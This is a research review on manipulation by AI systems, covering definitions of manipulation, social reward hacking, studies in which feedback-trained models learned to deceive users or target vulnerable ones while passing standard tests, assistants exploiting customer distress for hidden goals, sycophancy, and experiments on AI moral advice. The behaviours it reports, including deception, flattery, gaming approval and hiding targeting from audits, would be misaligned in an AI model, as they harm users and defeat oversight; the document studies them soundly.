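Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes options, but both do so openly. Lying is one kind of manipulation, as when someone gets a partner to clean the house by falsely saying that their mother is coming to visit. Playing on guilt or desire is another, if the target does not realize it is happening.

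The companion's reply seems to exploit a weakness, the woman's fear of being judged. Whether it hides anything is less clear, because she can read the word "toxic" but cannot see why the companion used it. The friend's behaviour may have prompted the word, or the companion may have used it because similar replies kept earlier users talking. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. By that definition, the reply could be manipulative even though she noticed every word.

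Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, were concerned with systems that manipulate people without their designers meaning them to. They do not settle on one definition. They describe four properties that a definition might use:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person would have earned the system more reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective.
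- **Covertness:** the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** on one definition they discuss, the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

Researchers can look for an incentive by drawing a causal diagram. If the company trained the companion to increase time on the app, there is a path from the reply to fewer evenings with the friend, then to more time on the app, and then to more reward. This does not prove that the system follows the incentive, since it might have picked up the remark from advice forums in its training text. Covertness is hard to measure by asking users, because the question may prompt them to say that they felt influenced. Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without the conversation. The woman's state beforehand is a poor substitute, because people change anyway,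 often for the better.

The two approaches give different answers when the details of the case change.

| Version of the case | Susser and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells the companion to turn users against friends who criticise the app | Manipulation, if users cannot see what is going on | Not their main concern, because a designer intends it |
| Training on user ratings produces the remark, and nobody planned it | Not manipulation, unless the system itself can have intentions | There is an incentive; intent needs separate evidence |
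| The companion openly says that it is playing on her fear to keep her on the app | At most a failed attempt at manipulation | Covertness is low, but there may still be incentive, intent and harm |
| The friend really is cruel, and the woman is better off without her | Still manipulation if it was covert and intended, though perhaps justified | No overall harm, but the other three properties may be present |

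The open version is a problem for any account of manipulation that requires secrecy. The woman might know that the companion is playing on her fear and still give in, and philosophers who define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason could object. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns against linking the two too closely.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation harms autonomy, because its target acts for reasons she cannot recognise. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim. In the woman's case, one might test whether she can still describe the quarrel from her friend's side and change her mind about it.

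### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

If nobody at the company planned the remark, the hidden-influence account implies that either the companion has intentions of its own or the woman has lost a friend without anyone manipulating her.

Carroll and colleagues avoid this choice by using a notion of intent that makes no claim about a mind. Under one proposal they review, a system intended an action it performed if it had alternatives and, according to its own model of the world, could expect none of them to work out better. This is hard to check in a language model, whose model of the world cannot be inspected. Another approach is to change what the action achieves and see whether the behaviour changes too. Researchers could retrain the companion so that criticising friends no longer led to longer use. If the criticism stopped, its purpose had probably been to prolong use. Even so,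 all the adjustment may have happened during training, and the finished model may only be repeating what worked then.

Other definitions are broader. The philosopher Marcia Baron, writing about people, argues that manipulators need not realise they are manipulating, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. That would cover a company that trains its AI on user ratings and ignores evidence that flattery earns high ones. Kenton and colleagues' definition, written for language models, does not require intent. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for a system's safety even when it behaves in ways they did not foresee.

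Intent matters most for assigning blame and for law, where some bans cover only purposeful techniques. It matters less to the woman, who loses her friend either way. Knowing whether there was intent could still help engineers predict what a fix will do, because a system that adapts its tactics may get around a rule that would have stopped an accidental habit.

Some researchers count manipulative tactics instead. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harm of the process, which bypasses a person's reasoning, from the harm of the outcome. The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, one of which, "othering and maligning", would probably cover the remark about the friend. When they told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to use such cues in conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they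 gave it only a covert goal, 8.8% did. Counting cues can show how a model behaves, but across the 10,101 participants in the experiments, the frequency of cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

### Why trust and intimacy raise the risk

Manipulators need to know where someone is weak. Susser and colleagues describe how firms infer these weaknesses from people's online activity. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never targeted advertisements this way. An AI companion can rely less on inference because its users tell it what they fear, often believing they are talking to a friend.

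Affection can also make people less critical. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) cite research which found that people are more willing to take advice from other people they feel close to, and that this closeness can impair their judgement. Kirk and colleagues expect AI systems that remember their users and adapt to them to have the same effects.

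Direct evidence about AI advisers comes mostly from short conversations with strangers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity. The more an adviser agreed with them and reassured them, the less manipulative they judged it to be, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both human and AI advisers. Agreement may have made people less alert to manipulation, or the agreeable advisers may have put less pressure on them. Average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to ChatGPT, those who talked to another participant and those who had no adviser. The conversations with ChatGPT lasted about four minutes, too short to show much about the influence of an AI companion someone has used for several months.

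An AI adviser with a hidden aim can lead people to worse choices than a neutral one. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people, some of whom were asked how they would handle invented emotional problems, such as a conflict with another person. One of the four options was a good way of coping, and the others were poor ones, such as self-blame. People moved to a poor option in 12.8% of cases with a neutral adviser and in 42.3% with an adviser that had a hidden aim. Also giving the adviser a list of psychological tactics made no further difference (41.5%).

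In these emotional problems, more than three quarters of the people given a manipulative adviser still found it helpful, and fewer than one in ten mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. They had no long relationship with the adviser that might explain their trust. Because the problems were hypothetical, the trial cannot show how often such advice would change what people do in their own lives.

The privacy of the conversation removes another safeguard, because the companion has only the woman's account of her friend and nobody who knows the friend is there to correct it. If the companion then succeeds in separating them, the woman also loses the person who had noticed how much time she was spending on the app.

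### Social reward hacking

Engineers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues extend the idea to relationships. In what they call social reward hacking, an AI uses social and emotional cues to change what a user wants or perceives, and so gains a short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation, a personal disclosure or a good rating. Their examples include flattery and a companion app that urges users not to delete it. A recommendation system can do something similar by shifting people's tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply.

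In ordinary training, engineers tend to treat the user's preferences as a fixed target and the user's rating as a measure of success. A close relationship with an AI can change both. Once the woman has dropped her friend, she has fewer people to talk to, so she may want more from the companion and rate it more highly. The product would then appear to improve while her life got worse. Neither account of manipulation fully covers this, because it can happen without secrecy or intent. Kirk and colleagues suspect that it is most worrying when it is unintended, because people at least know to guard against an attacker.

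Invented numbers show how training on approval could single out a minority. Suppose that 98% of users approve of honest advice 70% of the time and of flattery 60% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 40% of the time and of flattery 90% of the time. A chatbot could then follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.40 | 0.694 |
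| Flattery for everyone | 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.90 | 0.606 |
| Flattery for the 2%, honest advice for the rest | 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90 | 0.704 |

The highest score goes to a chatbot that is honest with most people and flatters the few who reward it. Per million conversations, it receives 10,000 more approvals than the honest one, all of them from the 2%. Flattering everyone scores worst, and a developer might wrongly conclude from this that training on approval protects honesty. Training that rewards only approval will push the model towards flattering the 2%, provided that it can tell the two groups apart, even if it makes some mistakes. If it recognises everyone in the 2%, it can also flatter about a tenth of the other users by mistake before being honest with everybody would score better.

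Such a chatbot could easily pass inspection. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain, on average, two with the vulnerable group, and about 13% of such samples would contain none. Scripted tests would miss the problem if none of their messages sounded like those users' messages.

The example also depends on who gives the rating. The model usually has no information it could exploit about a paid rater who compares two answers. But when users rate their own conversations, their messages can give the model clues about them.

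### Tests of targeting

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this pattern in a simulation. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used four settings:

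- People told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- People asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
- People were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
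- People asked political questions that revealed their views. The model learned to agree, however extreme the views were.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users doing so. The background text included hints that those users were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and still treated the others properly. It did the same when the text contained other clues instead of hints of gullibility.

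The obvious safeguards were unreliable. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the filtering replaced lying with subtler attempts to discourage people from taking their trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

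The researchers also had the models write out their reasoning before replying. The models nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and some wrote that they would mislead users for their own benefit. Written reasoning does not reliably show how a model arrived at its answer, so these statements do not establish intent, and Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them.

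The study showed that training on approval can produce targeting, but not that any company's chatbot had learned it. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and no real people took part. Later studies have tested parts of the idea.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misleading or otherwise harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, although often from a low level. In one model's sales pitches, for example, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. El and Zou did not examine whether the models treated vulnerable people differently.

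*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on real people's preferences and, two years after collecting them, had 530 of the same people talk to it. On scales from 1 to 10, the training raised sycophancy by 0.50 and attempts to build a personal relationship by 0.63. People gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait, even after the researchers allowed for length. This is good evidence that training on people's approval pushes models towards flattery. The evidence for targeting individuals is weaker, since tailoring the model to each person improved ratings by only about 1.5 points out of 100 over training on everyone's preferences together. The study also casts doubt on simulated users, which read a person's conversations with four models and picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

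*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models directly for targeting, but gave them a goal instead of training it into them. In one example, an airline's assistant has secret instructions to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. When a customer mentions that money is extremely tight, the assistant recommends the voucher "considering how tight things are". Fourteen models pushed the hidden goal, and twelve used the customer's distress or money trouble to do so. The other model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

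Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were no more likely to have this used against them than customers who said they had family and friends. But when a model did exploit their isolation, it most often presented itself as the one they could rely on. In the same study, two people read replies that pushed an option and judged whether the assistant had secret instructions. When the instructions included hiding the goal, one person was right only 56% of the time and the other 66%.

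Recent models can therefore use a weakness that a user has disclosed against that user if a company tells them to pursue a hidden goal. How often they do so depends heavily on the instructions and the task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found the most extreme rates only under explicitly permissive instructions, which are not typical of products in use. None of these later studies tested whether approval from real users teaches a model to single out vulnerable ones. Users do seem to give the kind of approval that could teach this, because Sharma and colleagues found that they gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement.

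### When persuasion helps

An adviser that never influenced anyone would be useless. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, people with the neutral adviser moved to the best way of coping in 28.2% of the emotional cases, more than twice as often as they moved to a poor one. The woman's friend may really be cruel, in which case a companion that says so and explains why might help her leave a friendship that hurts her.

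A good outcome does not show that the influence was acceptable. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulating its customers, even if the benefit justifies it. An appeal to emotion does not make influence manipulative either, since the woman might be right to feel angry when accurately reminded of how the friend insulted her.

The cases differ in whether the influence depends on reasons the person can examine. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as influence that succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. If the companion points the woman to three occasions when the friend mocked her, she can compare them with her own memory and decide whether they justify the word "toxic". Learning that the company earns more when she stays on the app would not make those occasions weaker evidence. But if the reply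 worked only because it soothed her fear of being judged, it would probably stop persuading her once she knew about the company's incentive.

Researchers can test for the difference without determining what the companion intends. They could write two accounts of the quarrel that are identical except that the friend criticises the app in one and praises it in the other. If the companion calls the friend toxic only when she criticises the app, the friend's treatment of the woman cannot be the reason. Similar answers would rule out that bias, but the companion might still be too quick to condemn any friend who disagrees with its user. To check for that, they would need a third account in which the friend is plainly right.

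## Experiments on whether AI moral advice changes judgement

In most experiments on AI moral advice, researchers give people a dilemma with some advice, then compare the answers of those who received opposite advice. If the answers differ, the advice had an effect. The reason for the effect is harder to find, because one person may change her answer after finding the chatbot's reasons convincing, while another defers to its verdict, and both will give the same answer.

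### Trolley problems

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ran a test within a month of ChatGPT's release. They asked the chatbot, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one of the six alongside a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

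In both versions, people found the sacrifice more acceptable when the advice favoured it, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. The effect was almost as strong when people knew the advice came from ChatGPT as when the researchers attributed it to "a moral advisor".

Afterwards, 80% of participants said that they would have made the same judgement without any advice. But the judgements they said they would have made differed according to which advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand, and many participants must have underestimated how much the advice influenced them. Participants estimated that only 67% of the others would have made the same judgement without advice.

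Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion in advance, and it removes people who never read the advice. It may also remove people who read it and were unimpressed, in which case the effect on ordinary readers is smaller than reported. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether both kinds of advice worked or only one.

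*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added a group in Japan that received no advice. Of the 111 people in that group, 50.5% approved of pulling the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Another 1,814 people each answered one of four questions after reading advice written by GPT-4, which the researcher attributed either to ChatGPT or to an expert. Advice shifted answers in the switch version but had no detectable effect in the bridge version, where Krügel and colleagues had seen the majority opinion reverse. Ikeda suggests that judgements based on strong negative emotion are harder to change. The two experiments also differed in country, advice and which participants the researchers kept, any of which might explain the conflicting results.

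Ikeda also found that people who generally struggle with decisions and worry about getting them wrong were more likely to follow advice, whether from an expert or from ChatGPT. How much participants trusted AI made no difference.

In a later experiment with 1,269 people, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, tested whether people accept moral advice more readily when it comes with reasons. Participants read about a dilemma that involved sacrificing someone and saw what looked like a screenshot of ChatGPT's advice, with or without a short justification. The justification did not make them accept the advice more readily, and this was also true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser.

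The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, because someone who dislikes both options can let an adviser choose. If this is right, people follow chatbots for that reason rather than because they see them as moral authorities, and a human adviser would serve just as well. Chatbots differ in being available for almost any question.

### The laptop and the uncle

Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests, because few people will ever have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one conflict, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants indicated what the person should do on a slider from −50 (take the higher price) to 50 (keep the promise).

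GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The selfish advice described the online price as a fair opportunity, listed uses for the extra $100 and predicted that the uncle would understand. The altruistic advice appealed to trust and integrity and predicted that the uncle's gratitude would bring more joy than the money.

The researchers wanted to tell whether people defer to an adviser or are persuaded by its reasons. If people defer to advisers they trust, the same advice should change their judgements more when it comes from a more trusted adviser. If they weigh the reasons for themselves, the adviser's identity should matter little, and advice should have less effect when it gives no reasons.

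An experiment with 189 people and six dilemmas tested whether the adviser's identity changed the effect of moral advice. Participants read advice attributed either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, an invented philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice, and the label made no detectable difference. The advice's effect varied between dilemmas. Among people who thought the advice came from ChatGPT, it was statistically clear in only three of the six.

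Next, 490 people judged a dilemma and then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers said they were developing. It was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version about teammates who did no work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version's advice at 38.0 and the useless version's at −33.4. Everyone then read a sensible piece of advice about the original dilemma that appeared to come from the same chatbot, and judged the dilemma again.

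Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points, counting movement in either direction. This average includes people who moved against the advice and people who would have put the slider somewhere else the second time anyway. If one person moves up 10 points and another moves down 10, the average is 10 but the net change is zero.

The net changes, calculated from the published statistical model, are more informative. Selfish advice moved people about 17.6 points towards selfishness, whichever version of AdviceAI they had used. Altruistic advice moved people about 6 points towards altruism if they had used the useful version and about 11 if they had used the useless one, which had recommended potted plants as a cure for lazy colleagues. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance, so the useless version was apparently as persuasive as the useful one.

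These shifts are probably larger than those for a typical dilemma, because for this experiment the researchers deliberately chose two dilemmas, the laptop and one about a used car, in which the advice had already worked. The useless version's average quality rating also rose to 0.6 after the sensible advice, and the gap between the two versions shrank from about 71 points to about 30. People may therefore no longer have thought so badly of the useless version when they gave their final answers.

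### Removing the reasons

Neither experiment showed people deferring to an adviser because they trusted it. The results could mean that people were weighing the reasons, or that they accepted any advice that looked sensible. To find out which, Landes and colleagues gave selfish advice to another 663 people in one of three forms:

- **Good reasons:** the original advice about selling the laptop.
- **No reasons:** a recommendation to sell for more money, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma so that the text was about as long.
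- **Absurd reasons:** a recommendation to sell for more money because, among other things, laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

Advice without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards selling online. Advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging by the published averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. Advice with absurd reasons had the opposite effect, moving people 6.9 points towards keeping the promise.

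| What the researchers varied | Expected if people defer to advisers they trust | Expected if people weigh the reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: ChatGPT or a philosopher | The more trusted adviser has more effect | Little difference | No detectable difference |
| AdviceAI's earlier advice: useful or useless | The useful version has more effect | Little difference | No detectable difference |
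| Good reasons or no reasons | Little difference | Advice with reasons has more effect | No detectable difference |
| No reasons or absurd reasons | Little difference, unless the absurdity destroys trust | Neither has much effect | Advice without reasons worked; absurd reasons backfired |

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice one piece at a time, checking whether each piece "seems good enough" and moving towards its recommendation if nothing looks wrong. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites the same experiment as evidence that people do not adopt AI advice blindly. Both descriptions fit the results, because people rejected nonsensical advice but accepted recommendations that came without an argument.

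The evidence for deference comes mainly from comparing advice that gave good reasons with advice that gave none, and it should be treated with caution. The experiment detected no difference between the two, but there may still have been one. Judging by the spread of answers in the rest of the experiment, good reasons could have added as much as 7 points, which would double the effect of a bare recommendation. The version without reasons also reminded readers that the laptop would fetch $300 online, and some may have seen the extra $100 as a good reason without the chatbot arguing for it.

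The experiment shows that reasons were unnecessary for the average shift in judgement, but not that nobody used them. Even if advice with and without reasons had shifted judgements equally, people who received good reasons may have found them convincing, although a bare recommendation would have moved them just as far.

Researchers could test this by telling people who had changed their answers that a coin toss had determined which side AdviceAI took. Those who had deferred to it would no longer have a reason for their new answer and should return to their old one, while those who had come to believe that the uncle would not mind should keep the new one. Researchers could also ask about a similar case, such as a promise to sell a bicycle to a friend, to see whether people could apply the reason elsewhere, which is part of what philosophers mean by moral understanding.

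A group that judged the dilemma twice without advice would also help. The participants started well towards the altruistic end, at about 25 on the scale, and some might have drifted back towards the middle just from being asked again. This drift could account for some of the 6.9 points that the bare recommendation seemed to produce, though it cannot explain why people who read absurd reasons moved the opposite way.

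Participants' own reports of the chatbot's influence were a poor measure of how much their answers changed. Those given good reasons were more likely to say that the chatbot had made them rethink, but their answers had not changed detectably more than those of people given no reasons. Participants also largely rejected the idea that the chatbot's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer.

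### Stated trust and actual influence

People consistently say that they trust AI moral advisers less than human ones. In four studies with a total of 2,604 people, Myers and Everett found this distrust even when the AI and the human gave the same kind of advice. Participants trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it aimed at the best overall result even if someone had to be harmed. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser.

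*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports the same pattern beyond Britain. Its 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI, but they still moved their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (based on duties and rules).

The same gap appeared in the laptop experiments. People rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), but the philosopher's advice did not influence them more. Those who had used the useless AdviceAI said they were less willing to follow its advice, but their judgements then shifted about as much as everyone else's.

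Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers across four studies. In one study, participants received advice from both at once. When the advisers disagreed, participants went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, and showed no general preference for the human. In another, participants made a decision before receiving advice, and many changed it when the advice opposed it. In dilemmas about sacrificing someone, advice to follow moral rules reliably influenced participants, whereas utilitarian advice had little effect. Both AI and human advisers may therefore find it easier to push people towards common moral rules than away from them.

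Part of the explanation may be that a trust rating concerns the adviser in general, while a judgement about the laptop concerns one case, where the advice is in front of the reader and looks reasonable. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue more broadly that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the context. A survey in which most people say they would never trust a chatbot on a moral question is therefore weak evidence that chatbots do not influence them.

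People tend to rate AI moral advice highly when they judge the text alone. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with advice from The Ethicist, Appiah's column in the New York Times. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes another experiment, in which people compared pairs of answers without being told that a computer had written one of each pair. They generally rated the AI's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent. After being told, they correctly identified the AI's answer about 80% of the time, partly from its choice of words.

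High ratings like these do not show that the advice is right, because the raters were not involved in the problem and could not find out how the advice turned out. But the ratings help explain why people who distrust AI advisers still take their advice. If readers only check whether advice seems good enough, they will usually accept advice that is thoughtful and well written.

### What deferring users would absorb

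The harm done by deferring to an AI depends on the advice it gives. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In dilemmas between following a moral rule and producing good consequences, the models were more inclined than people to do nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act.

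Most of the models also tended to answer "no", however the researchers phrased the question. Someone with the laptop might ask, "Should I keep my deal with my uncle?" and be told no. If she had asked, "Should I back out of my deal with my uncle?", she might also have been told no, which is the opposite advice. People in the study showed no such bias. The researchers found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from posts on the internet forum Reddit.

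Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced the biases to that training. One possible reason is that raters prefer a cautious manner, and "no" is often the cautious answer to a request. The models date from 2024, and later ones may have different biases, but the result shows how training can give a chatbot a moral leaning that its developers presumably did not intend.

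A user who asks only once is unlikely to notice that the AI contradicts itself. She sees one answer, probably with plausible reasons, and the experiments suggest that plausible advice is enough to change people's judgements. If she also asked the question the other way round, she would see the contradiction and have to decide which answer to believe.

Experiments on puzzles with known answers show how easily people accept an AI's plausible mistakes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people problems that have a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult an AI assistant. They secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. People were 25 percentage points more accurate than those with no assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.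 Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of their own intuition or reasoning. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate it.

The advice about sentient laptops failed because it was obviously absurd. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave wrong answers that looked right, and people often accepted them. Bad moral advice from a chatbot is much more likely to be plausible in this way. The comparison has limits, because a puzzle has one correct answer and people may be happy to let an assistant find it. They may care more about reaching their own view on a moral question, such as what they owe an uncle.

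### From invented dilemmas to real decisions

In nearly all the moral experiments, paid volunteers read about an invented situation and said what ought to be done. Krügel and colleagues paid participants $1.25 for about five minutes, which gave them a reason to read quickly and accept whatever looked sensible. The uncle in the scenario was invented, so they did not risk disappointing anyone, and they may have moved the slider partly because they guessed that the researchers expected it. These conditions could exaggerate the effect of advice.

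Other features of these experiments could lead them to understate the effect of AI advice on judgement. The participants had not chosen to ask for help, while real users often ask because they are stuck. Real users also tell the chatbot about their own circumstances and can question it for as long as they like. Landes and colleagues' participants did talk to AdviceAI, but about other problems, and the advice being tested was a prewritten passage. The advice also came from models that are now old. Newer ones may argue better, in which case good reasons might make more difference than they did in 2024.

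These experiments also do not show how long a change lasts, because they measured judgements straight after the advice or within the same session. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effect may fade fairly quickly, because people who were never convinced by a reason have little to make them keep a new view.

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, came closer to testing real decisions. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the UK population. Each chose to answer questions about health, careers or relationships. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them to spend 20 minutes discussing a personal problem in that area with GPT-4o, and the rest to discuss a hobby or interest with it. Two to three weeks later, about 95% reported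 back on what they had done.

Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. Among people whose conversations were about relationships, where moral questions are most likely to come up, the figure was 70.5%.

People who follow a chatbot's advice are not necessarily deferring to it. Someone whom GPT-4o advised to ring her sister may have agreed with the reasons for it, or may have planned to ring anyway. The trial had no comparison groups that received advice from a person or thought about the problem alone, so it cannot show how many people would have done the same without the chatbot. It also relied on participants' own reports, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear that. People were more likely to follow advice they had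 found surprising, which suggests that the advice did more than confirm existing plans. However, the researchers did not control how surprising the advice was, so they cannot say that surprise made people more likely to follow it.

People said they had followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the stakes made no statistically detectable difference. An AI grader estimated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was. Few participants received advice at the very top of the scale, so the result provides little evidence about decisions such as whether to divorce.

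Information about the user had a small effect. When GPT-4o had details such as the person's age, circumstances and questionnaire answers, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without them. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger with commercial chatbots, which may remember dozens or hundreds of earlier conversations.

The advice did not make people feel better in the long run. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, so people who are ready to act on advice may also be more likely to improve.

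The study also found no sign of widespread harm. Symptoms of anxiety or depression worsened markedly in between 6% and 8% of participants, and the rate was similar whatever they had talked about. The researchers had added a filter to block potentially harmful replies. They estimate that without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply.

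## Trials of flattering advice, dependence and loss of skill

When a sycophantic chatbot misjudges a user's conduct, it usually excuses someone who was at fault, whereas an adviser that errs at random will also sometimes blame users who did nothing wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side, and then tested how such replies affect people who have quarrelled with someone.

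### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 general requests for personal advice. The second contained 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, deceptive or illegal, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The third contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The vote had gone against the poster in all 2,000. A separate language model then classified each reply by whether it affirmed what the user had done.

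On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They affirmed the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and the user in 47% of the harmful ones. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points, since the paper's chart for the general requests shows the models 48 points above a human rate of 39%. Read that way, the models affirmed the user in about 87% of the general requests, more than twice as often as people did.

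These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only about 885 of the replies to the 3,027 general requests counted, so the 87% describes fewer than a third of its answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the findings held when the researchers also counted implicit affirmation.

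The Reddit figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The community had judged every poster in the set to be in the wrong, so a model guessing at random would have cleared about half of them. Separating flattery from poor judgement would also require posts in which the community had cleared the poster, to test whether the models wrongly blamed people as often as they wrongly excused them. However, the high rate of affirmation on general requests suggests that the models' mistakes tend to favour the user.

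The models rarely told users outright that they were right, which may be one reason why people in the experiments did not recognise the flattery. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user asked whether they were wrong to have pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

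In July 2026 *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect and called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, but questioned the human responses used for comparison, since "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" in real relationships (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Highly rated comments from strangers on Reddit, who have nothing to lose by being blunt, may therefore be an unusually harsh standard. Meng also warned that a less flattering chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

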